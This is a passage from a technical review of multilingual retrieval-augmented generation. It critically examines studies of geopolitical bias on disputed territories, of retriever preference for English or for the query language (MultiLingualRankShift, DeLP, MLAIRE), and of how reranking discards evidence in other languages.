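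In a separate run, Li and colleagues told GPT-4o to cite the passages it relied on, which shows whether the generator adds a preference of its own. It added little for English questions, where 94.8% of the citations went to English passages. For Korean questions, Korean text made up 54.7% of the passages but only 28.5% of the citations. For Traditional Chinese questions, Traditional Chinese text made up 34.1% of the passages but 44.9% of the citations. The share of citations going to the query language ranged from 0 to 100% among languages with little text online, and from roughly 20% to 60% among languages with more. Some of the wider spread must be chance, because several of the languages with little text have only a few questions each.

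### What the models answered

Single-language retrieval, which supplies evidence from the asker's own edition, raised the consistency of Command-R 35B from 66.4 to 75.2, and pooled retrieval raised it to 83.6. Cohere trained that model specifically for retrieval. GPT-4o was already fairly consistent without retrieval, at 82.7, but single-language retrieval lowered its score to 76.9.

Li and colleagues tested seven models in all, with the randomness setting at zero. Consistency came out as follows:

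| Model | No retrieval | Single-language | Pooled | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 76.9 | 85.2 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.6 | 72.9 | 77.9 | 86.6 |
| Command-R 35B | 66.4 | 75.2 | 83.6 | 79.8 |
| Command-R 7B | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.0 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.6 | 70.9 | 74.3 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3 3B | 62.4 | 62.2 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3 1B | 93.5 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 63.1 |

Pooled retrieval did better than single-language retrieval for all seven models, but better than no retrieval for only four. On territories with no clear controller, GPT-4o-mini's consistency fell from 80.0 without retrieval to 68.8 with pooled passages.

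Llama 3 1B without retrieval has the highest consistency in the table, at 93.5. In English it named the controlling country 42.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Presumably it picked the same option on the list whatever the question was. Retrieval changed this behavior. With single-language passages, the model's factuality rose to 54.7 while its consistency fell by 29 points, so judging the system on consistency alone would make retrieval look harmful.

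The bias scores from the same run, where zero is best, give pooling stronger support:

| Model | No retrieval | Single-language | Pooled | English only | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.3 | 12.4 | 2.4 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 7.0 | −4.5 |
| Command-R 35B | 31.2 | 12.9 | 6.1 | 15.8 | −0.8 |
| Command-R 7B | 3.5 | 45.8 | 40.9 | 29.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.4 | 24.5 | 13.0 | 4.6 | −9.0 |
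| Llama 3 3B | −5.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 6.2 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3 1B | 6.3 | 11.3 | 18.4 | 25.4 | −6.1 |

Retrieval reduced geopolitical bias in the four models that Li and colleagues discuss in detail (the two GPT models, the larger Command-R and Llama 3 8B) but not in two of the others, although they write that it does so reliably. Command-R 7B had almost no bias without retrieval and a large bias with it. When asked in the controller's language in single-language mode, it named the controller for 83.2% of territories, up from 66.5% without retrieval. When asked in the other claimants' languages, it did so for 57.1%, down from 64.2%. Each side's passages moved its answers towards that side, and pooling the passages barely reduced the bias.

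Single-language retrieval cut GPT-4o-mini's bias from 21.3 to 3.0 and also lowered its consistency. Its answers differed across languages more often, but the differences no longer corresponded to who controlled the territory.

Factuality changed much less. It is scored only on the 161 territories with a known controller, so one territory changes the score by about 0.6 points. GPT-4o rose from 77.0 without retrieval to 81.4 with single-language passages and 80.1 with pooled ones, gains of seven and five territories. Command-R 35B gained three territories with single-language retrieval and none with pooled. Three of the modes amount to the same search when the question is in English. GPT-4o scored 81.4, 80.7 and 81.4 with them, so a difference of one territory is probably noise.

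### Swapping the passages

Higher scores with retrieval could come from the editions' viewpoints or just from the extra text, which might make a model's answers more or less consistent whatever its content. The swapped mode helps separate these explanations by pairing each question with passages in a different language. If the passages have a national slant, a model asked about Ceuta in Spanish but given Arabic passages should favour Morocco more, and the bias score should fall below zero.

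Five of the seven models showed this effect, most clearly Llama 3 8B. With passages in the query language, it named the controller for 75.5% of territories when asked in the controller's language and 60.6% when asked in another claimant's. With the same questions but swapped passages, the figures were 63.7% and 70.0%.

GPT-4o was an exception. Its bias fell from 12.4 in single-language mode to 4.7 with swapped passages but stayed above zero, so its own leaning still outweighed the passages' influence. Command-R 7B's bias also stayed well above zero.

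This is the study's best evidence that the choice of edition changes answers. But the swap changes both the content and the language of the passages. GPT-4's answers had already favoured different countries when only the question's language changed, so Arabic passages might make a model more likely to assign Ceuta to Morocco, whatever their content. Translating the swapped passages into the question's language would separate the two explanations.

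### The Spratly Islands and Crimea

Six governments claim the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and several of them hold different islands, so no single name is a correct answer to the question of who governs the group. Most of the passages that the system retrieved were neutral or irrelevant. GPT-4o answered as follows, where the last column applies the consistency formula to each row:

| Retrieval | English | Malay | Tagalog | Vietnamese | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Consistency |
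|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | China | China | 46.7 |
| Single-language | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | China | China | 46.7 |
| Pooled | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | China | 66.7 |
| English only | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | 100 |

The model did not always favour the country associated with the language of the question. In Malay and Tagalog it named Vietnam over Malaysia and the Philippines, and in traditional Chinese, which the dataset uses for Taiwan, it named the People's Republic. When given English passages, most of which favoured no claimant, it answered Vietnam in every language. These answers are perfectly consistent, but the choice of Vietnam is arbitrary and the passages don't support it.

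Three of GPT-4o-mini's six answers changed when Li and colleagues had it cite its sources, still with single-language retrieval. The English and Malay answers went from Vietnam to China, and the Tagalog answer went from China to the Philippines. The model cited the neutral English passage for both Vietnam and China, depending on the language of the question. That passage lists the administrative unit to which each claimant assigns the islands. In its simplified Chinese explanation, the model picked out the entry for Sansha, in the Chinese province of Hainan.

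Most of the passages on Crimea favoured Ukraine, including some from the Russian edition of Wikipedia. One of these Russian passages states that the international community does not recognise the annexation and regards Crimea as Ukrainian territory. A system that searches only Russian Wikipedia therefore does not necessarily retrieve the Russian government's view.

On Crimea, GPT-4o answered "Ukraine" in English, Russian and Ukrainian, with or without retrieval. GPT-4o-mini switched from "Russia" to "Ukraine" in all three languages when retrieval was added, so its consistency was 100 both with and without it. Each answer fits one reading of the question, since Russia has controlled most of the peninsula since 2014 and most countries regard it as part of Ukraine. An answer that gave both facts would serve a user better, but the multiple-choice format doesn't allow one.

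Retrieved passages can change a model's answer even when they favour neither side. In the dispute between China and North Korea over islands in the Yalu River, most of the retrieved passages were irrelevant in most modes, and the relevant ones were all neutral. GPT-4o answered China throughout. GPT-4o-mini also answered China in every language without retrieval, but it switched to North Korea for some languages in three of the four modes reported. One of these switches can't be due to the passages. In English, it answered "North Korea" in single-language mode and "China" in the mode that adds English to the query language, even though both modes should retrieve the same text for an English question.

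### Does pooling help?

Li and colleagues conclude that retrieving from several languages makes answers more robust, and that earlier worries about conflicting evidence "may be over-stated", at least for a source like Wikipedia. With multilingual retrieval, all seven models were more consistent and five were less biased than when they searched only the Wikipedia edition in the asker's language.

Pooling compares less well with English-only retrieval, which gave more consistent answers for five models, but not for Command-R 35B or Llama 3 1B. This is expected because every question about a territory then draws on the same English articles. A system could be just as consistent if it searched only the Moroccan press or only one claimant's encyclopedia. With English-only retrieval, the answers given to a user in Morocco would agree with the others because that user would never see an Arabic source.

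Bias was again lower with pooled retrieval than with English-only retrieval for five of the seven models. GPT-4o's bias was 2.4 with pooled passages and 10.9 with English ones, even though its consistency with English passages was 90.1. Few of its answers differed between languages when it used English passages, but the differences tended to follow the division between claimants.

*Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Question Answering Task*, a paper on general knowledge questions, reports that retrieving directly from several languages introduces inconsistencies because the content varies between them. It also tested translating the question into English and searching there, which suffered from limited coverage, and it proposes translating the retrieved documents instead. Its finding on inconsistency is compatible with the case for pooling if the two studies'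 baselines differ, with pooling being more consistent than giving each asker a separate language edition but usually less consistent than giving everyone the English one.

It is also unclear why pooling works. Li and colleagues credit the range of perspectives, but pooling also retrieved more relevant passages. With OpenAI's embeddings, GPT-4o judged 35% of the pooled passages relevant to the question of ownership, compared with 26% in single-language mode. For a language with a small edition, pooling may replace paragraphs about rivers and bus routes with paragraphs about the dispute, which could make the answers more consistent without balancing different views.

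Testing the explanation would require knowing which side each passage supports, and the viewpoint labels are too unreliable for that. GPT-4o judged only 21.5% of the passages in the dataset relevant, under a strict definition that required them to discuss ownership. In a sample, its relevance labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators (0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1), but agreement on viewpoint was 0.26, and 0.11 for Chinese passages.

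The guidelines for human annotators also have problems. Annotators were supposed to mark the training example "Ceuta is a Moroccan city under Spanish sovereignty" as supporting Spain because Spain controls the city, but a Moroccan nationalist could have written that sentence. Similarly, in one Spanish-language passage, the head of an Argentine research centre describes the Falklands as part of Britain's strategic system of power, and the dataset labels the passage pro-British.

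Pooling had a clearer effect on the answers. Without retrieval, GPT-4o named the controlling country for 77.4% of territories when asked in that country's language and for 67.7% when asked in another claimant's. With pooled passages, the figures were 78.1% and 76.2%. Pooling therefore mainly made GPT-4o more likely to tell people asking in another claimant's language that the territory belongs to the country controlling it. This is an improvement if the question is who governs Ceuta, but if the question is who has the better claim, a bias score of zero could mean that people asking in every claimant's language get the controlling country's answer.

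The factuality score leans the same way because it rewards answers that match English Wikipedia's list of controllers. Li and colleagues compared the list's August 2021 and May 2023 versions and found that 21 of the 181 territories in both had changed between a named controller and "Unknown", each time because of an editor's decision. The passages retrieved for English questions were also almost exclusively in English, so a good factuality score under pooling gives very little evidence about whether passages in Arabic or Hindi help or harm.

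Some of the inconsistency may come from limited language proficiency rather than politics. Llama 3 officially supports eight languages, and a model with little proficiency in Tigrinya will give unstable answers in it on any topic. Wikipedia's neutrality policy probably also keeps the passages closer in viewpoint than those from other sources would be, an effect that is lost when the same test uses state media.

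All seven models date from 2024, and their results show no clear trend that would help predict how newer models behave. Pooled retrieval raised the bias by 37 points in the 7-billion-parameter version of Command-R but lowered it by 25 points in the 35-billion-parameter version.

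## Whether retrievers prefer English or the evidence is in English

English passages may fill a result list because the retriever is biased towards English or because the most useful passages are in English. Correcting the retriever would help in the first case but not in the second, where good passages in Korean or Arabic are scarce. Two studies led by Jeonghyun Park of Chung-Ang University in Seoul, published in 2025 and 2026, reached opposite conclusions about which explanation is correct.

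### Translating passages to see whether they rise

*Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (Park and Lee, 2025) introduced a measure called MultiLingualRankShift. A retriever first ranks passages in many languages for a question. A translation model then translates the passages in other languages into the question's language, and an encoder ranks them again. If a passage ranks higher the second time, the retriever presumably ranked it lower because of its original language.

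For a question $q$, let $r_d$ be the rank of passage $d$ before translation and $r'_d$ its rank afterwards. The score is the number of places gained as a percentage of the most that the passages could gain:

$$\text{MLRS}_q = 100\times\frac{\sum_d \max(r_d-r'_d,\,0)}{\sum_d (r_d-1)}$$

Park and Lee illustrate this with a Korean question about who wrote *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, simplified to three passages:

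| Original language | Rank before | Rank after translation into Korean | Places gained | Most it could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 7 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Russian | 20 | 8 | 12 | 19 |
| Spanish | 36 | 14 | 22 | 35 |

The passages gain 34 places out of a possible 60, which gives a score of 56.7. The Italian passage falls five places, but the formula counts a fall as zero.

To measure how much a retriever favours English for Korean questions, the same procedure translates the passages into English and ranks them against the Korean question. Park and Lee did this for eight languages with 2,827 questions from MKQA, a set of translated English search questions. They used the encoder bge-m3 for the first ranking, and bge-m3 and two other encoders for the second.

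With bge-m3, English scored higher than the question's own language for questions in all seven other languages. For Portuguese questions, English scored 46.6 and Portuguese 39.2. For Korean questions, English scored 43.5 and Korean 41.2. For English questions, English scored 56.0 and every other language scored between 33 and 37. Park and Lee concluded that retrievers favour both English and the language of the question.

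The scale makes small differences hard to interpret. A retriever that ignored language would leave the order almost unchanged after a perfect translation and score close to 0. But because falls in rank count as zero, randomly reordering $n$ passages would score $100(n+1)/3n$ on average, or 34 for a list of 50. Many published scores are close to 34, so they could come from noise in the translations.

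Park and Lee also ran a small test with a better translator, GPT-4o-mini, on 100 questions and the top ten passages. Korean questions now scored higher with Korean (47.2) than with English (42.6), and Chinese questions scored slightly higher with Chinese. French and Spanish questions still scored higher with English, by 3.4 and 4.8 points. The English lead disappeared for two of the four other languages, although Park and Lee describe these results as consistent with the main ones.

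### DKM-RAG: translating and rewriting the passages

Park and Lee's remedy, DKM-RAG, changes the generator's input but not the retriever. The system retrieves and reranks passages in all languages, then translates the selected ones into the question's language. A language model rewrites each translation, removing irrelevant text and adding information about the subject from its training. The generator receives both the translations and the rewritten versions.

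The scores below are for the generator Aya Expanse 8B. Each score is the share of the reference answer's three-character sequences that appear in the output.

| Passages given to the generator | English questions | Chinese questions | Korean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As retrieved, in mixed languages | 80.1 | 32.6 | 40.6 |
| Translated into the question's language | 79.3 | 38.3 | 49.7 |
| Rewritten versions only | 81.1 | 39.4 | 46.2 |
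| Both (DKM-RAG) | 82.6 | 44.6 | 55.0 |

Translation alone accounts for 9 of the 14 points gained in Korean. However, the measure doesn't penalize extra text, and the results are suspiciously uniform. Four generators that had scored between 26.8 and 40.6 on Korean questions all scored between 54.8 and 55.0 with DKM-RAG.

The gain from DKM-RAG was much smaller when Park's group tested it again in 2026 with larger generators. On Korean questions, DKM-RAG lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 0.7 points but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1.3 and DeepSeek v3.1's by 6.1.

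DKM-RAG could also introduce bias on disputed subjects, though neither study tested this. The rewriting model draws on what it learned in training, so a rewritten passage about Ceuta could contain the bias that models show without retrieval, and the generator would treat it as evidence.

### The reply: DeLP

In *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026), Park, Kim and colleagues argue that MultiLingualRankShift mostly reflects which language the evidence is in. Translating Korean questions into English before searching raised the share of correct passages found in the top 50 from 15.6% to 24.8%. Park, Kim and colleagues attribute such gains to where the correct passages are, which by their count is overwhelmingly English Wikipedia. Many researchers had instead credited the models' better command of English.

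They estimate three influences on the raw score, which they call priors:

- **Exposure** is the average share of a language among the top 50 passages retrieved for questions in a given language.
- **Location of the correct passage** is the share of questions for which a language edition has the reference page.
- **Topic locality** is the share of questions about places or cultures associated with a language. GPT-4o-mini assigned each question one language, such as Chinese for a question about when Hong Kong returned to China.

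A regression then predicts the raw score for each pair of question and passage languages from these priors. It also includes the size of the edition, the typical length of its passages and an indicator for whether the two languages are the same. They use ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so keeps the estimates stable when the predictors overlap, as these do. The corrected score, DeLP (Debiased Language Preference), is what the prediction fails to explain, plus the overall average $\mu$ to keep it on the original scale:

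$$\text{DeLP}(L_q,L_d)=s(L_q,L_d)-\hat{s}(L_q,L_d)+\mu$$

Here $s$ is the raw score for questions in language $L_q$ and passages in language $L_d$, and $\hat{s}$ is the predicted one. For Korean questions, the scores averaged over three encoders are:

| Passage language | Raw score | DeLP |
|---|---|---|
| English | 44.4 | 37.7 |
| Korean | 42.2 | 43.4 |
| Japanese | 38.2 | 43.6 |
| French | 36.8 | 34.9 |
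| Spanish | 36.2 | 34.8 |
| Italian | 36.0 | 34.7 |
| Portuguese | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| Chinese | 35.4 | 41.8 |

For English passages, the regression predicts a score 6.7 points above average, and the correction subtracts those points. English then falls from first place to fourth, and Japanese narrowly overtakes Korean. With one encoder, the correlation between preference and exposure falls from 0.994 to 0.142. Park, Kim and colleagues conclude that the English preference resulted largely from which language the evidence is in, and that retrievers favour passages in the language of the question.

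### DELTA: putting both languages in the query

DELTA, the remedy based on this finding, rewrites the question before the search. One language model translates it into English, and another supplies likely article titles in both languages, alternative names and a short hint about the place. DELTA then combines these with the original question into one long query.

It controls the balance between languages by repetition. If a model's confidence that the question is specific to a culture is at least 60%, it includes the original wording twice, or three times if the confidence is at least 85%. Otherwise it includes the English translation twice and the original once.

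For example, a Korean user asks when South Korea last hosted the Olympics. DELTA repeats the Korean question three times and finds a passage that mentions both the 1988 Games in Seoul and the 2018 Games in PyeongChang. The system correctly answers 2018. With only an English translation as the query, it finds a passage about South Korea's medals and answers 1988.

DELTA had the best average score with all three generators:

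| Generator | Original question | English translation | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 51.3 | 58.8 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8 | 52.8 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 45.5 | 55.3 | 58.2 |

These are averages over eight languages, except in the translation column, which leaves out English. For questions already in English, DELTA lowered Qwen3's score from 70.1 to 63.9 because the query then contains repeated text.

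DELTA reportedly takes 1.1 to 1.5 seconds per question, compared with 1.2 to 2.1 for English translation. But it needs both a translation and another model call, so it should take longer than translation alone. These figures probably include only the time spent generating the answer.

Much of DELTA's gain may come from the generator rather than from retrieval. In a separate test, Park, Kim and colleagues kept the retrieved passages fixed and changed only the question shown to the generator. Adding the English translation raised the average score from 63.1 to 71.6, and adding DELTA's other cues as well raised it only to 72.9. A better score with DELTA is therefore weak evidence for their theory about what retrievers prefer.

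DELTA can also change which country an answer is about. When asked in Korean who was president during the Korean War, it retrieved a passage on Syngman Rhee, the president of South Korea. The paper counts this as a failure because the reference answer is Truman and Eisenhower. But MKQA's questions come from English speakers, and Rhee is arguably the better answer for someone asking in Korean.

For questions about a territorial dispute, the same mechanism could bias retrieval further towards one side. DELTA would probably classify an Arabic question about Ceuta as culture-specific and repeat the Arabic wording, which might bring in more Arabic passages, though nobody has tested this.

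### How well the correction holds up

The fall in correlation from 0.994 to 0.142 is not good evidence that DeLP works. The residuals of an ordinary regression are always uncorrelated with the predictors, even if the predictors are the wrong ones. With ridge regression, the residuals can remain slightly correlated with the predictors, but a large fall was still to be expected.

The exposure prior is a more serious problem, because it comes from the retriever's own top 50 results. If a retriever favours English, it will return more English passages, and the regression will count them as exposure and subtract the effect. An estimate of exposure would have to come from something the retriever can't influence, such as the size of each edition, which the regression already includes separately.

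The corrected scores also support the conclusion less clearly than the paper suggests:

| Question language | Own language, raw | English, raw | Own language, DeLP | English, DeLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 45.8 | 45.4 | 50.6 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 45.5 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 38.7 |
| Portuguese | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 40.6 |
| Korean | 42.2 | 44.4 | 43.4 | 37.7 |
| French | 43.7 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 41.2 |
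| Italian | 41.7 | 47.3 | 39.1 | 40.6 |
| Spanish | 41.3 | 47.4 | 38.2 | 40.7 |

French, Italian and Spanish questions still score higher with English passages than with passages in their own language. Passages in the question's own language score highest for only four of the eight languages, counting English. Some of the corrected scores are hard to believe. Spanish questions score higher with Chinese passages (40.4) than with Spanish ones, and the own-language scores for Spanish and Portuguese, which are closely related, are now eight points apart.

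The regression also subtracts the same-language indicator, which is another odd choice. In an ordinary regression, the indicator would absorb the whole average advantage of matching languages and bring the average own-language score down to the overall mean of 38.3. The published own-language scores average 44.6, presumably because the ridge penalty kept the indicator's weight small. The size of the remaining preference therefore depends partly on the penalty strength the researchers chose. This flaw would hide a same-language preference, so it doesn't explain the one they found.

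Park, Kim and colleagues also ran a controlled check, moving the correct answers step by step from entirely Korean passages to entirely English ones. A score corrected for location should have stayed nearly constant. The raw score varied over 10.4 points and DeLP over 9.6, a reduction of 7.6%. The difference is statistically significant, but most of the effect of location remains.

### Where the correct passages come from

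Both studies depend on reference passages that annotators chose from English Wikipedia for an earlier dataset, KILT. Park, Kim and colleagues looked for equivalents in other language editions by following Wikipedia's links from each English page and checking whether the linked page was in their collection. They report finding the reference page in English for 73.3% of test items and in Korean for 0.83%.

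This method can't find a Korean page that answers the question under a different subject, or one that nobody has linked to the English page. It also counts a linked page as a source even if that page lacks the answer. The paper acknowledges that the measure doesn't show whether a question is answerable from a given edition. The annotators worked only with English Wikipedia, so the evidence would look concentrated in English even if other editions contained the same answers.

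The Korean percentage may also be too low because its denominator, 36,751, counts each of the 2,827 questions once for each of 13 query languages. All translations of a question share the same reference pages, so a Korean count that included every translation would be a multiple of 13, and 306 is not. If 306 is instead the number of distinct questions, the Korean share is 10.8%, which is still small but 13 times as large.

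The paper's figures on what the retriever returned show why the two studies could disagree. For Korean questions, 17.4% of the retrieved passages were in Korean and 23.1% in English. Whether this amounts to a preference depends on what a neutral retriever would return:

| Passages | Share retrieved for Korean questions | Relative to the edition's share of all passages | Relative to an equal share for each of 13 editions |
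|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 17.4% | 14.3 times | 2.3 times |
| English | 23.1% | 1.2 times | 3.0 times |

The retriever strongly favours Korean if results should reflect the size of each edition, but it favours English if each edition should supply the same number of passages. The right baseline is probably between these two, because the English edition covers more subjects, but each edition usually has just one article on a given film or politician.

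### Tests on exact translations

Researchers can avoid this problem by searching a collection in which every passage exists in several languages. The evidence is then equally available in each language, so any difference in rank between versions of a passage comes from the language or the quality of the translation.

*MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 retrievers this way on three datasets. Its Language Preference Rate is the share of questions for which the retriever scores the version in the question's language above all other versions of the same passage. The last row gives the rate for a random choice, which depends on the number of versions.

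| Retriever | MLQA (usually 3–4 versions) | XQuAD (12 versions) | Belebele (122 versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 96.2% | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 53.0% | 76.5% | 73.2% |
| bge-m3 | 53.8% | 64.4% | 39.3% |
| paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM | 36.9% | 23.5% | 11.6% |
| Random choice | 25–33% | 8.3% | 0.8% |

All four favour the question's language, but to very different degrees. This supports the conclusion of Park, Kim and colleagues much better than DeLP does. It also raises doubts about the scores in both of Park's studies, which included bge-m3 and MiniLM among their encoders. Those two differ by 41 points on XQuAD, but their own-language scores were within two points of each other in every language, before and after the correction. This may be partly because bge-m3 produced the initial ranking in every case.

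A general preference for English is harder to find. A retriever with that preference should choose the English version most reliably when the question is in English, but Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so for only 53% of English questions. That was its lowest rate of matching the question's language among the 12 languages, and its rate for Greek was 97%. The results for jina-colbert-v2 fit a preference for English better, since it chose the matching version for 90% of English questions and 64% of Spanish ones.

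Some of the English preference may be specific to Romance languages. When Qwen3-Embedding-8B and multilingual-e5-large did not select the Romance-language version, they often selected one in a Germanic language, the group that includes English. The preference for English also remained for French and Spanish questions in Park and Lee's test with the better translator and in the DeLP scores. None of these results is strong by itself, but they all support this possibility.

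In *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) report that most multilingual retrievers lean towards English. They searched collections with two versions of each passage, one in English and one in another language, and recorded how far down the search results a user must read to find both versions. With multilingual-e5-base, the average was rank 53 for English questions and rank 651 for Chinese ones.

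That figure doesn't show which version was missing, however. In the *MLAIRE* tests, the same model scored the Chinese version highest for every Chinese question, so the version far down the list was almost certainly the English one. This suggests a preference for Chinese. With bge-m3, the average rank was about 15 in both languages.

In *SHIFT*, a later paper from the same research group, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect more directly, as the share of correct passages in other languages that a retriever found among its top 20. For Chinese questions, multilingual-e5-large found 19.5% and bge-m3 found 81.3%. They then calculated the average difference between the embeddings of a passage and its translation, and subtracted part of it from the embedding of every stored passage in another language. This raised the share found by multilingual-e5-large to 80.2%. Since the passages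 hadn't changed, most of the problem was in how the model encoded language.

To rule out the location of the evidence as an explanation, *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) removes all correct passages from the top 20 and counts the languages of the rest. Passages in the question's language were still overrepresented among these irrelevant results.

The training examples may be the cause. Jang and colleagues note in *MLAIRE* that multilingual-e5 was trained on questions paired with passages in the same language, while Qwen3-Embedding was also trained on pairs in different languages. They haven't tested this explanation by training otherwise identical models on each kind of pair.

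### When favouring the user's language is justified

A preference for the question's language isn't always a fault. Jang and colleagues argue that a passage is more useful if the person who asked can read and check it. They cite earlier studies in which users preferred results in the language of their query, but didn't run a user study themselves.

Generators can also benefit from passages in the language of the question. Jang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the correct passage either in English or in the question's language. When the question was not in English, the model answered less accurately with the English passage and more often replied in the wrong language. In Park and Lee's results, Aya Expanse likewise scored higher on Korean questions when the same passages were translated into Korean (49.7) rather than English (38.1).

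This is a good argument when the passages say the same thing, because the user then loses nothing by getting the Korean version, but it fails when they differ. In 2010, a retriever that favoured Dutch would have given a Dutch reader a passage on Srebrenica that was easier to read but lacked the English article's accusations of Dutch complicity.

The *MLAIRE* measure can't detect this problem because it only compares translations of the same passage. Jang and colleagues therefore warn against using it alone to choose a retriever. They also say evidence in another language may be equally useful, or better, when a subject is better covered in that language.

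Retrievers can favor a passage's language over its relevance. On MLQA, the top result from multilingual-e5-large was in the right language but irrelevant for 39% of questions, compared with 13% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

The language of the question also influences the generator more when sources disagree. *Where's Waldo?* reports a test on 100 questions in which each model received two Wikipedia articles and four web documents, half in English and half in another language. Changing the language of the question had little effect when only one of the Wikipedia articles contained the fact, but a much larger effect when the two articles contradicted each other.

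A system could select passages from all editions by content rather than language and then translate them for the user, as DKM-RAG does before its rewriting step. This takes longer and can introduce translation errors, but it would let a Dutch reader see the English article's account of the Dutch role. The retriever would still have to rank the English passage high enough to be selected.

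## How reranking discards evidence in other languages

Even when the retriever finds useful evidence in another language, the reranker can discard it. Wang and colleagues studied this step on MKQA questions with their 13-language system. The system uses bge-m3 to retrieve 50 passages, then one of two rerankers, BGE-Reranker-V2-M3 or Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, to keep five. Chirkova, Rau and colleagues had built the same pipeline earlier in *Retrieval-augmented generation in multilingual settings* (2024), and their results are a useful check on the newer ones.

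### How much goes to English and the query language

Wang and colleagues report in their introduction that more than 70% of the passages the BGE reranker selects are in English or the query language, but in their results section they give a figure of around 60%.

The lower figure is probably right. The paper also reports an entropy of 2.03 for the selection, which measures how evenly the passages are spread over the languages. It doesn't state the unit, but most software uses natural logarithms by default. If the paper did too, the entropy could be at most 1.82 with two of the 13 languages making up 70% of the selection. An entropy of 2.03 limits their share to 61%.

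The retriever accounts for much of this share. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* uses the same questions and retriever and lists the languages of the 50 passages before reranking. English and the query language together made up about 45% of them, averaged over the 13 query languages. They would have made up about 15% if every language had an equal share. The reranker therefore raised their share by roughly 15 points.

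A good reranker might do the same if the best passages were in those languages. Wang and colleagues try to rule this out by estimating how well the system could have done.

### The best-language upper bound

They sorted the 50 passages by language and reranked each group separately, keeping up to five passages per language. The generator answered the question once from each group, and only the highest score counted. The scores use the same three-character measure as the DKM-RAG results.

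| Generator | Qwen3 reranker | BGE reranker | Best language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.1 | 48.9 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.9 | 46.7 | 61.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the retriever had already found the necessary evidence and the reranker failed to select it. But picking the highest score requires the reference answer, which a real system doesn't have. The best of several attempts also scores higher than a typical attempt even if no group contains better evidence than the others. Suppose a generator answers four questions from three groups of useless passages and guesses right once with each:

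| Question | English group | Spanish group | Korean group | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 |

The best score averages 75, although nobody could have reached it without knowing the answers. If each of $n$ attempts is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is

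$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.25$, this is 58% for three attempts and 98% for 13. Real attempts are far from independent, because the same model makes them all and the passages share many facts, so the published bound is less inflated than this. Wang and colleagues don't estimate how inflated it is. They could have sorted the same passages into random groups of the same sizes and again kept the best score, which would show how much of the gain is unrelated to language.

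An earlier experiment suggests the inflation is large. Chirkova and colleagues gave their generator, Command-R 35B, the passages annotators had marked as containing the answer, which removed any error from retrieval or reranking. The table compares the resulting gain in points with the gain from the best-language method for Llama with the BGE reranker.

| Question language | Gain from annotated passages | Gain from best language |
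|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| French | 3.9 | 12.3 |
| Russian | 5.6 | 16.1 |
| Korean | 10.2 | 15.5 |

The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different generators and Chirkova and colleagues searched only English Wikipedia in this test. Still, if the annotated passages improve English answers by only one point, a better choice of language is unlikely to add nine.

Outdated questions may also inflate the bound. Chirkova and colleagues read 150 answers in Russian, Chinese and French and found that 20 were to questions about facts that change over time. With up to 13 attempts, one may succeed because an old article in one edition happens to match an old reference answer.

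Even the paper's main example of a discarded passage is a poor illustration of language bias. The question, in English, is who plays the blue lady in the film *The Fifth Element*. A German passage that names the actress, Maïwenn, came tenth, and the generator wrongly answered Milla Jovovich, the film's female lead. Wang and colleagues blame a preference for passages in the query language, but the five passages the reranker selected were in Spanish, English, Italian, Russian and Chinese. All five were about the film, but none gave the answer.

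### Two definitions of useful evidence

Wang and colleagues also use their upper bound to estimate which languages the useful evidence is in. For each question, the language that produced the best answer gets a weight of 1, and languages that tie share it equally. On average, the weights are spread over many languages, and none dominates. However, as the last section described, the *Query Fusion* paper found the correct pages overwhelmingly in English.

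Both results can be true because the papers define useful evidence differently. One defines it as the page that an annotator chose in English Wikipedia, or a page in another edition that Wikipedia links to it. The other defines it as any group of passages from which a model produces the reference answer. For example, the English, French, German, Spanish and Italian editions might all correctly say who wrote a famous novel. Under the first definition, the annotated page is in English, perhaps with linked equivalents. Under the second, each language gets a weight of 0.2. If every question were like this, English would always be sufficient but would get only a fifth of the total weight.

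Ties also arise when the model can answer a question without retrieved passages, as Command-R did often enough to score 58.4 on the English questions. On such a question, a group of irrelevant Finnish passages may do as well as a group containing the answer, and Finnish then counts as a source of useful evidence.

A spread of weights therefore doesn't show that a system needs many languages. A more informative measure would be how often the English group gives a wrong answer while another group gives the right one, but Wang and colleagues don't report this.

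Chirkova and colleagues provide a more direct test by changing which editions the system can search. These are their average scores for questions in languages other than English:

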